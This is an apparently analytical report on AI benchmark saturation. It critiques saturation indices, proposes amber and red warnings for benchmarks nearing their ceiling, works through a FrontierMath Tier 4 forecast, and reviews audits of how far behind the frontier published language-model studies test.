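The same leaderboard can land in the lowest band or the highest, depending on the value of $a$. Only $a=1$ gives the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because the tests in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with $a=1$ the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated merely because of their size. This reasoning has some merit, since on a test of 100,000 questions a gap of 0.3 points can be statistically significant even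 though no user would notice it.

But 0.5 is a compromise and does not follow from any statistical argument. It makes the standard error 4.7 times larger on a test of 500 questions and 5.6 times larger on one of 1,000. Both exceed the factor of about 3 that Miller measured on DROP and the 2.5 that Messing's finding implies.

On LiveCodeBench, which the study lists as having 1,000 programming problems, the first- and fifth-ranked models are 3.9 points apart. The index is 0.77, so the study counts the test as saturated. But the gap is 2.9 times the ordinary standard error, which is enough to tell the two models apart even after allowing for the fact that they were picked as the best and worst of five.

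The bands also fit badly with the study's own rule that models are statistically alike when the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly 1.96 gives an $S$ of 0.02, so by that rule every benchmark with a higher index fails to separate its top five models. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22 ($R = 1.23$), yet Akhtar and colleagues describe it as strongly discriminating. Their description is reasonable, since the 11.4-point gap on its 2,500 questions is almost nine ordinary standard errors. $S$ at $a=0.5$ is therefore a rough score for how tightly the top models cluster and can't serve as a significance test.

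### The study of 60 benchmarks

To see which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published on their models between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and a second person reviewed every entry.

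With $a$ at 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. The study tested six hypotheses about the causes:

| Hypothesis | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
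| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced, synthetic | Expert-written tests are less saturated than others of similar age; synthetic ones are too new to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | Three age groups; citations and use in reports | 42.9% saturated under two years old and 54.5% over five; not significant |
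| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Frequently cited benchmarks looked more saturated at first, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for age. The 40 benchmarks with known defects, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the 20 without. They were also 21 months older on average, so we can't tell from this study whether defects cause saturation or whether people have had longer to find defects in older benchmarks.

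The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the index from all these properties. Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects, while privacy, answer format and templates had no reliable ones. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but a regression with so many predictors can fit 60 data points closely without being able to predict a new one.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising against the same fixed target and because many tests are too small to resolve the remaining differences, though they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause. They recommend writing larger tests, refreshing the questions, publishing uncertainties and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

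### How well the findings hold up

Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that saturation rates increase with age, but the evidence is thin. With 60 benchmarks split into three age groups, each group has only about 20, and a difference of 12 points between two groups of that size would arise by chance nearly half the time. The mean index also changes little, from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. In the body of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues describe the trend as modest and not significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, describes it as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing. The age effect in the regression is somewhat better evidence, because a raw comparison can hide an effect if, for example, older tests also tend to be larger.

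The link between large tests and low saturation is partly built into the formula, because the number of questions, $n$, is one of its inputs. If the top scores are 95% and 90% and $a$ is 0.5, a test of 100 questions gets an index of 0.83 and a test of 10,000 gets 0.16. The study would have found some link even if test size had no effect on how the models score. Writing larger tests is still good advice because it reduces the standard error, but the survey adds little support for it.

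The claim that private test sets don't prevent saturation is the one most likely to mislead. Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets in their conference slides among the myths about what prevents saturation, and an earlier abstract of the study says that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". Four private benchmarks are too few to establish that. With 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated 6% of the time, so a count of saturated benchmarks would not have shown a statistically significant difference even if none of the private ones were saturated. Comparing the index values is more sensitive, but with four tests it could reveal only a large difference. Private questions serve mainly to keep answers out of training data, and a test can do that well even when its top models have nearly the same scores.

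Akhtar and colleagues' own checks show that the count of 29 depends on the exponent $a$. When they changed $a$ from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, and when they changed it to 0, only 23.3% did. Using three models instead of five left 48.3% in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. They say that the bands summarise a continuous score and are not strict thresholds, and that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band.

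That last reply is hard to reconcile with the result for $a=0$. Lowering $a$ can only raise $S$, so the 14 benchmarks in the top band must have stayed there. Those 14 are 23.3% of the 60, the full share that stayed in the same band, so the other 46 all moved up. Fifteen of them were in the "high" band and could move up only one. The other 31 started lower, and under the formula any test with more than about 170 questions skips at least one band unless its top scores are tens of points apart. Most of the 46 therefore moved more than one band, unless eight or more of those 31 tests were very small. The study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

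The count of 29 can also include stagnant benchmarks, because the index leaves out the ceiling condition in the study's definition of saturation. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, though its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation, but the 29 include it. A high index may be temporary, since their slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a technical breakthrough.

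*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* lists further limits. The sample favours widely used tests. Leaderboards may be incomplete or selective, and different leaderboards may score the same test differently. The error formula suits only scores that are averages over a fixed set of questions, so chess-style ratings and scores from repeated attempts need their own error estimates. Mistakes in the underlying data can also affect the results. The sample records in the paper list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, although it has 198. At $a=0.5$, this mistake would change the index only from 0.88 to 0.80, but with the ordinary standard error it would make an insignificant gap of 1.4 standard errors look significant, at 2.3.

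*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) argues that comparing leaderboard scores can't show what in a dataset makes its scores bunch together. The paired test has the same limitation. Both methods can show that the models are close, but explaining why requires examining the questions.

### A procedure for testing separation

An evaluator who can run the models should use the paired test. The saturation index is a fallback for people who have only a leaderboard.

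1. **Choose the models.** Take the newest flagship model from each leading developer instead of a leaderboard's top five, which may omit recent releases. Leave out near-copies, such as one model at two reasoning settings, because they score alike and make a test look saturated. Add an older model that is clearly weaker. If the test can't separate even that one from the rest, it is probably too small or too noisy.
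2. **Decide which gap would matter.** Set it before seeing any results. For a choice between two products it might be 2 points.
3. **Run the test.** Give each model four to six runs per question under comparable conditions, and keep every individual mark. As a check on the method, compare two sets of runs of the same model, which should show no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a check of this kind.
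4. **Compare every pair of models.** Average the runs for each question, take the difference between the two models and compute its standard error, clustered if the questions come in groups. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, use an exact test. Five models make ten pairs, so correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired and clustered comparisons of many models.
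5. **Read the confidence interval.** This is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or more after the correction. Suppose 2 points is the gap that matters. An interval from 1 to 5 points puts one model ahead, though perhaps by less than 2 points. An interval from −1 to 1.5 makes the two models equal for practical purposes. If it runs from −4 to 6, the test is too imprecise to decide.
6. **Compare the scores with the usable ceiling.** If the models are practically equal, this comparison decides between saturation and stagnation.

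An evaluator who has only a leaderboard can use Wang's rule to estimate the standard error of each score gap, though grouped questions would make that error larger. Anyone who quotes the saturation index should give it for $a=0.5$ and $a=1$, and list the top five scores.

The published result should include the date, model versions, harness and settings, number of questions and groups, and number of runs. It should also include each score with its standard error and each paired difference with its interval. For AI agents, it should include cost and reliability too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined 20 agent runs on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found that agents with statistically equal accuracy still differed in efficiency and reliability.

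## Setting a warning for benchmarks close to their limit

Good questions take months to write and check, so a benchmark's maintainers need to know that it is nearing its limit before the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. A near-threshold indicator warns them by estimating how much precision the benchmark has already lost as its best score rises.

### How precision falls as scores rise

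The estimate uses the S-shaped curve $p=\sigma(k(C-D))$, with $p$ for the model's score, $C$ for its capability, $D$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $k$ for the slope. An evaluator who reads the curve backwards, from score to capability, turns any error in the score into an error in capability. That error is larger where the curve is flatter. The steepness at a score $p$ is $kp(1-p)$, so

$$\text{SE}(C)=\frac{\text{SE}(p)}{k\,p(1-p)}$$

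$p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in capability about five times as large at 95%.

How fast precision falls depends on how the noise in the score varies with the score itself. If the noise is the same size at every score, the error in the capability estimate is smallest at 50% and doubles by 85.4%, where $p(1-p)$ has dropped from 1/4 to 1/8.

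Binomial noise, which comes from having a limited number of questions, shrinks towards the ends of the scale. With the usual standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the error in capability becomes

$$\text{SE}(C)=\frac{1}{k\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

This error doubles where $p(1-p)$ reaches 1/16, at a score of 93.3%. A reader commenting on *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that the curve matches a standard model in item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. Exam designers use "information", the inverse square of this error. Doubling the error cuts the information to a quarter, so for a model scoring 93%, a test of 100 questions gives about as much information as 25 questions pitched at the model's level.

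Real noise probably lies between the two cases. Scores scatter less near the top, but a model can also stray from the curve because its developer trained it heavily on mathematics or because the harness suits it, and adding questions won't remove those deviations. 85% is a reasonable early mark and 93% a reasonable late one. Neither depends on $k$, $D$ or $n$, so an evaluator can use them without fitting a curve. Setting the marks where the error reaches twice its smallest value is a convention, though, and someone who could tolerate four times that value would put them at 93% and 98%.

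The slope still determines how quickly models pass through the useful range, and Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly.

### Rescaling the score

The marks assume that scores can run from 0 to 100%. As a footnote in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, with other limits the midpoint of the curve no longer falls at 50%. If guessing alone earns a score of $f$ and the usable ceiling is $U$, an evaluator should convert the reported score $s$ to

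$$p=\frac{s-f}{U-f}$$

and compare that with the marks. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 94%, the early mark falls at a reported score of 84% and the late one at 89%. (Lucky guesses add some noise of their own, which moves the binomial mark up by about a point.)

MMLU's ceiling is somewhere between 93.5% and 95.1%. GPT-5's reported 92.5% therefore converts to between 96% and 99%, well past both marks.

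### A forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4

In *A benchmark is a sensor* (May 2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle and Mathias Bynke estimated each benchmark's noise from how far models' scores were from its fitted curve. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a score of 50% gave an ECI estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% gave 176 ± 4.

The log-odds of a score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise in a straight line with capability, so these two points give the slope. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%, which makes the slope 2.94 divided by 14.4, or about 0.204 per ECI point. The ± 0.75 therefore corresponds to noise of 3.8 percentage points in the score.

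Both forecasts appear to extend beyond the data. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covered the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, lists the model with an ECI of 159 and a Tier 4 score of 40%, up from 38%. The fitted curve gives 37% at that ECI, so it described the known scores well.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored near the top of FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the table in OpenAI's announcement gives 97.6%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch scores models on the 41 private ones. On 41 problems, a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

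On Ihle and Bynke's curve, a score of 40 out of 41 corresponds to an ECI of about 180, with an error of about 8. Epoch AI put Astra at 167, so the estimate is 13 points too high, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate of about 15 ECI points a year. The curve predicts that a model with an ECI of 167 would solve 75% of the problems, or 31 of the 41.

Much of the miss probably comes from faulty problems. In the same month as the post, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If a perfect solver would have been marked wrong on all 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%, so a curve that levels off at 100% was the wrong one to use.

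A rough repair is to make the curve level off at 62% while keeping the old curve's height and steepness at a score of 31%, half the new ceiling. This moves the midpoint to an ECI of about 158 and the slope to 0.28. The repaired curve still predicts a score of about 37% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old problems. On a sound set of problems, it converts Astra's 97.6% to an ECI of 171 and predicts that a model at 167 would solve 38 problems. This removes most of the gap between the predicted and actual results, but the repaired curve matches the old one at only one point and assumes that every error made its problem impossible to get right.

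The remaining gap of 4 points is easy to explain. On the repaired curve, solving 39 of the 41 problems instead of 40 would lower the estimate by 2.5 points, and solving all 41 would give no finite estimate. Astra may also be better at mathematics than at other things. Epoch AI notes that a model's mathematics results can imply a higher ECI than its overall results do. It also notes that ECI values shift slightly whenever new data come in.

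The "± 4" in the forecast covered only the scatter of scores around the curve, not the possibility that the curve itself was wrong, which matters most far from the data. Ihle and Bynke did advise readers to take the curves "with a huge grain of salt". An evaluator can safely conclude from a score of 95% that a model's ability is well above a benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above.

### When too few questions remain

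A benchmark has a headroom shortfall when even a score at the ceiling would not differ significantly from the current best. Detecting this only requires counting questions, so the curve isn't needed.

If all 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 are sound, and one model solves 41 while a later model solves all 43, the two models differ on only two problems. Two equally good models that differed on two problems would have a 50% chance of both going to the same model, so the result doesn't show that the later model is better at problems of this kind. Solving 41 of 43 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

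If every disagreement favours one model, there must be at least six of them for a sign test to give a significant result. A benchmark therefore has a headroom shortfall when its best model has fewer than six sound questions left to solve. The score at which that happens depends on the size of the test:

| Sound questions | Highest score that leaves six unsolved |
|---|---|
| 41 | 85.4% |
| 43 | 86.0% |
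| 100 | 94.0% |
| 198 | 97.0% |
| 500 | 98.8% |
| 2,500 | 99.8% |

Averaging over repeated runs doesn't help if the best model fails the same few questions every time.

By this definition, the corrected Tier 4 had a headroom shortfall on the day it came out. When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the new version on 12 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already solved 36 of the 41 problems (88%), leaving five. Astra later solved four more problems than Fable 5. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5 had, two equally capable models that disagreed on four problems would have all four disagreements favor the same model one time in eight.

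The same small test was useful when scores were lower. At the recent rate, models gain about 3.75 ECI points in three months. With the slope of 0.204 from Ihle and Bynke's figures, that gain raises a score of 50% to 68%, which is about eight more solved problems out of 43. It raises a score of 95% to 97.6%, which is about one more. Eight disagreements in the same direction are enough to be significant, but one never is. On a test this small, the expected gain from three months of progress drops below six problems once the best score passes about 68%, long before it reaches either of the precision marks.

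### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, proposed a broader measure that includes a projection of future scores. They collected the published results of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and rated the 158 benchmarks with results from at least three of them. The index is a weighted average of three parts, each running from 0 to 1:

| Part | How it is computed | Weight |
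|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range, combined with the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile scores | 32.63% |
| Anti-saturation | 80% from the room left above the average score, with capable models counting for more; 20% from the room left after a 30-day projection | 35.74% |
| Impact | The square root of the share of models that report the benchmark, with capable models counting for more | 31.63% |

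A statistical method sets the weights. It favours a part that varies widely among benchmarks and correlates little with the other two, so the weights don't reflect anyone's judgement of what makes a benchmark useful. The projection is

$$S_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(0,\;1-(\bar s+30r)\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean score of all the models and $r$ is the daily gain according to a straight line fitted to the scores over time.

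The index agrees with common opinion at the extremes. Zhu and colleagues found that seven benchmarks the field widely regards as saturated averaged 0.225, while five that developers still use for their best models averaged 0.605. The ranking was also stable when they added 16 models in June 2026, with a correlation of 0.985 among the benchmarks in both versions.

The overall score is a much less reliable warning in the middle of the list. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, ranks 16th of 158 although its anti-saturation score is only 0.115. GPQA Diamond, with 0.164, ranks 13th, one place above FrontierMath with 0.610. AIME and GPQA rank close to FrontierMath because of their impact scores, since 61 of the 117 models have reported results on AIME 2025 and 74 on GPQA Diamond, against 9 on FrontierMath. If impact were left out and the other two weights kept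 in the same proportion, FrontierMath would score 0.59, AIME 0.39 and GPQA 0.37. Popularity can help in choosing which benchmark to replace first, but it doesn't show how much room a test has left for higher scores.

The projection has a different problem. It follows the mean score of all models, but the best models run out of room first. Suppose nine models score 60% and one scores 97%. The mean is 63.7%, which suggests 36 points of room when the best model has 3. For AIME 2025, the mean projected for 30 days ahead is 87.2%, which is lower than the index's current average of 88.8%, because that average gives capable models more weight. Zhu and colleagues concede that a straight line can miss sudden saturation, and they intend the projection only as a near-term signal. They found that changing the window to 20 or 40 days left the top 20 benchmarks the same, but the projection makes up just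 7% of the index, so this would be expected whether or not its forecasts are good.

The discrimination part can also miss bunched scores. Its threshold is 2% of the observed range, so it shrinks as the scores get closer together, and it doesn't depend on the number of questions. The threshold cannot exceed 2 points, but each of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 is worth 3.3 points, so a lead of one problem in a single run counts as a real difference. HumanEval, an old programming test, has a perfect 1.0 on this measure, based on four models, although it is in the saturated group.

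Finally, the index uses 100% as the highest possible score on an ordinary test. FrontierMath's weighted average was 39.6%, which seemed to leave about 60 points for improvement. If the highest possible score on the old version was between 58% and 67%, as the later corrections suggest, 18 to 27 points were left.

The anti-saturation score is more useful on its own. All seven benchmarks in the saturated group score below 0.18 on it, and all five in the active group score above 0.27. A cut-off of 0.2 would separate the two groups and also flag AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. That cut-off comes from the same twelve benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on others.

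### A rule for amber and red warnings

A better projection would start from the best score, measure it against the usable ceiling and follow the S-curve. If $p$ is the best rescaled score and $\Delta C$ the expected gain in capability, the next score should be about

$$p_{\text{next}}=\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+k\,\Delta C\right)$$

An evaluator who doesn't know the slope can assume that the log-odds will rise as much over the next quarter as they did over the last one. A quarter is a more useful horizon than 30 days because a replacement benchmark takes at least three months to build.

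The warning rule combines this projection with the precision marks and the count of questions. Like the indicator itself, it is a working proposal.

1. Take the best model's score, averaged over several runs, and rescale it with both the lowest and the highest plausible ceiling.
2. Count the sound questions that the model still fails.
3. Give a red warning if the rescaled score is 93% or more, or if fewer than six sound questions remain.
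4. Otherwise, give an amber warning if the rescaled score is 85% or more, or if the projection meets either red condition within a quarter.

Applied to benchmarks with known or estimated ceilings, the rule gives these results:

| Benchmark and best model | Score | Usable ceiling | Rescaled score | Sound questions left | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 62% | 65% | About 11 | Amber |
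| Corrected Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 100% | 88% | 5 | Red |
| Corrected Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 100% | 98% | 1 | Red |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 95.45–100% | 94–100% | 0–9 | Red |
| MMLU, GPT-5 | 92.5% | 93.5–95.1% | 96–99% | 140–360 | Red |

The old Tier 4 gets an amber warning because of the projection. On the repaired curve, another quarter of progress would have left about five of its roughly 30 sound problems unsolved. This warning relies on hindsight, because Epoch didn't find most of the errors until May and June. If the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, the same 40% score triggers no warning.

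Chance will cause false alarms on small tests. A model with a true success rate of 80% on problems like those in the corrected Tier 4 will reach the amber mark, 35 of 41, about 26% of the time. Because the rule uses the best score, false alarms are more likely when several models are equally good. With five such models and independent errors, at least one would reach the mark 78% of the time. Waiting for a second developer's model to reach the mark would prevent many of these alarms but would add some delay.

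An audit that is too strict has the same effect. If the true ceiling is 98% and the auditors put it at 90%, a score of 84% rescales to 93% instead of 86%, and the warning changes from amber to red. Rescaling the score with the lowest and highest plausible ceilings shows whether the warning depends on the audit, and for GPQA Diamond it doesn't.

Large tests such as MMLU can trigger a red warning while they still have many sound questions left. At the 93% mark, the error is twice its smallest value, but with 14,000 questions both values are tiny. The maintainer of a large test should compare the leading models question by question before giving up on it. In MMLU's case, the range of the estimated ceiling is wider than the gap between GPT-5's score and the bottom of that range, so many of the questions that appear to be left may be faulty.

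Uneven difficulty can also make the curve misleading. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a designer may have clustered a benchmark's tasks around one level of difficulty. If 900 of 1,000 tasks are moderately hard and 100 are extremely hard, the best score will pass the amber mark and stall near 90%, even though the last 100 tasks could still measure progress over several generations of models. Plotting how many models solve each task would reveal the two groups.

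The rule can also fail to warn in time. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. With a slope of 0.204 and 15 ECI points of progress a year, the best score takes about 23 months to rise from 5% to 95%, but only three and a half months to rise from the amber mark to the red one. The two marks are 4.3 ECI points apart, so a single strong release can pass both at once. For a steep benchmark with few questions, the maintainer should start work on the replacement when the best score passes 50%.

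## Measuring how out of date a published result is

A published score stays the same while new models come out, so even a result from a sound benchmark falls further behind with each release. The stale-degree indicator measures how far behind it is. For a result obtained with model $m$, its value at date $t$ is

$$S(t)=F(t)-C_m$$

where $F(t)$ is the ECI value of the most capable model available at that date and $C_m$ is the value of the tested model. If the researchers ran the test at date $t_0$, the indicator splits into two parts:

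$$S(t)=\underbrace{\big[F(t_0)-C_m\big]}_{\text{gap at testing}}+\underbrace{\big[F(t)-F(t_0)\big]}_{\text{growth since}}$$

The gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time of testing depends on which model the researchers chose. That gap has since grown by the same amount for every study run on the same date, including those that tested the best model available.

Suppose a study tested GPT-4o in November 2024. Epoch AI's figures put GPT-4o at 128.8 and the frontier at that time at 136.6.

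| Date | Frontier | Gap at testing | Growth since | Stale degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 136.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 7.8 | 13.4 | 21.2 |
| September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.8 | About 30 | About 38 |

By September 2026, the lag was 38 points, about four-fifths of which had built up after the test. Testing the best model of November 2024 would have reduced the lag only to 30 points.

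The total gap depends only on the tested model and today's frontier. Readers need the test date to separate the gap that existed at the time of the test from the gap that has opened since. This shows whether the researchers started with a weak model or the result has aged. All the index values should come from the same edition of the ECI.

An evaluator also has to decide which models count as available. Gringras and Salahshoor, who measure the gap at testing in their audit of published studies, count any model offered publicly or commercially. They also planned to measure the distance to the best reasonably priced model, but they didn't have the historical prices.

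### Time, generations and settings

Lag is easiest to understand when measured in time, which doesn't require an index. Our GPT-4o study was 22 months old in September 2026. But age alone can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. For example, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but have clearly different ECI values.

A month of lag also doesn't always make a result equally out of date. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked researchers' use of 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Models from 2019 reached their peak use after about four years, and models from 2023 after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter, and the time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter. Some of this shortening may come from the data ending in 2025, before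 a model from 2023 could have shown a four-year rise, but Trišović reports that the result holds with different minimum ages for the models. The study measures popularity, though, and a model can lose users without being much worse than its successor.

Model generations offer another way to express a lag in ECI points. Gringras and Salahshoor compared four pairs of models one major generation apart, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The newer models scored 9.9 to 16.3 ECI points higher, with an average gain of 12.3, so a lag of 38 points is about three generations. The conversion is rough because developers decide what to call a new generation.

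The effect of weak settings is harder to express in points because it varies from task to task. For each benchmark, the ECI uses a model's best score across the settings tried, so $C_m$ reflects the model's best tested performance. A study that ran the model without reasoning or tools probably measured lower performance, and the indicator doesn't include that shortfall. An evaluator should list the missing settings instead of subtracting a guess, and should record any setting the paper doesn't mention as "unknown" rather than "off".

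Combining these readings into one staleness score can hide why a result is out of date. For example, one study might test last year's best model with reasoning and tools, while another tests this month's best model with a bare prompt. A combined score could rate them equally stale, even though updating the first requires testing a newer model and updating the second requires rerunning the same model with better settings.

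Combined figures also depend heavily on the rule for combining. Gringras and Salahshoor avoid a weighted total, but they count the papers that meet three conditions: the model is at least 12 points behind, an important setting is missing or unreported, and the conclusion is hard to interpret. They call a conclusion hard to interpret if the paper both lacks a human comparison and generalises to AI as a whole. In fields where they expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers meet all three conditions. The figure rises to 36.8% if either flaw is enough to make a conclusion hard to interpret. Under the original definition, it falls to 1 paper in 9,434 if reasoning, tools and scaffolding (the agent harness) must all be missing or unreported, instead of just one of them.

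Gringras and Salahshoor also show how several handicaps might compound on SWE-bench Verified. Nine successive downgrades lower the score from 80.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 9.9%. Only three steps come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates, and multiplying them assumes that the handicaps don't interact. The paper presents the 9.9% as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to use the implied eightfold loss as a correction factor for other studies.

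### How far behind published studies are

For their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models published from January 2022 to early April 2026. They found 112,303 candidate records, of which 18,574 met their criteria. A language model identified the models each paper had tested from its title and abstract. If there were several, the audit used the one with the highest ECI value, which makes the paper look less out of date.

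The median gap at testing was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be computed, and the gap grew by 4.07 points per publication year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gaps at testing don't include growth since then, so the results are further behind today. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026, and by September those papers were about 38 points behind.

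The 10.45 depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read (877 of 4,757) give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

| Assumed delay before publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
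|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers with both a known test date and an index value, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Assuming a one-year delay between testing and publication gives nearly the same median, but this may not mean that most researchers test that early, because a year is too long for many papers. In 5,359 cases the tested model had not yet come out a year before publication, so the audit moved the assumed test date to the model's release date. This lowers the median, because the frontier only rises and a model's gap is therefore smallest on the day it comes out.

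The papers that give test dates are also not typical. They make up 28% of papers in medicine but only 5% in coding. The readable full texts, from which the dated papers come, include more work from 2023 and 2024 and less from 2026. This matters because the median gap was 2.21 points for papers published in 2024 and 14.01 for later ones. Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to choose a current model.

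The true median gap could therefore be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 points. At the frontier's average pace over the period, 12.5 points a year, this is a lag of three to fourteen months. It is much more certain that papers usually test models below the frontier. With the 180-day assumption, 10,341 papers had tested a model below the frontier and 2,174 had tested the frontier model. The median gap was also positive on two other capability scales, whatever the assumed delay. Anyone who cites the 10.45-point figure should also give the 3.52 and explain that most of the dates used to calculate the larger figure are assumed.

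Vague model names add another error. Many papers identify their model only as "ChatGPT", which has run on a succession of models, and the audit treats all of these as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. In 189 such papers, the full text named the actual model. The audit overstated the gap in 119 of them and got it right in the other 70. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowers the overall median to 7.49 points.

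Even an exact gap wouldn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. They reran none of the tests, and the ECI measures general ability, so a lag of 38 points doesn't show how much better current models are at a specific task such as reading heart traces.

The audit did not find larger gaps overall in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones (estimated difference −0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). Larger gaps would be expected if old models were the main cause of reported failures, so the result gives some reason for caution about that explanation. The evidence is weak because the papers test different tasks and set their own standards for success.

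The lag does the most harm when a paper draws conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the particular models it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this, and the practice is becoming more common.

### Medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured lag in time instead of index points. They analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, published between January 2023 and June 2026. They counted the lag from the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract to that paper's publication, so it includes the publishing delay. They could compute it for 5,775 records.

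The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a model with no further releases gets a quarter older every quarter. To account for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. Medical researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing.

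Randomised trials, which usually give the strongest evidence about treatments and tools, tested especially old models. Adjusted for publication date, their median lag was 4.6 quarters longer than in the reference group of other empirical studies. The study attributes this to the choice of model. Of the trials with a computable lag, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still receiving updates, trials lagged only 0.02 quarters more than the reference group. Other study designs also differed little from the reference group, though studies comparing several models were 0.28 quarters more current.

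Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that rigorous research doesn't have to be out of date, and suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model with a newer one. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence that slow research isn't to blame is weak, because only 22 trials tested a current family and the 95% interval for their difference runs from half a quarter less to half a quarter more.

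The study's method of dating models also hides delays. If a paper names GPT-4, the study uses the date of the newest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out, even if the researchers used a version from two years earlier. This keeps the measured lag short for every current model family, so the lag can differ little between study designs. A slow trial can also end up in the "discontinued" group because the developer stopped updating the model during the trial, so an apparently poor choice of model may instead reflect the trial's length.

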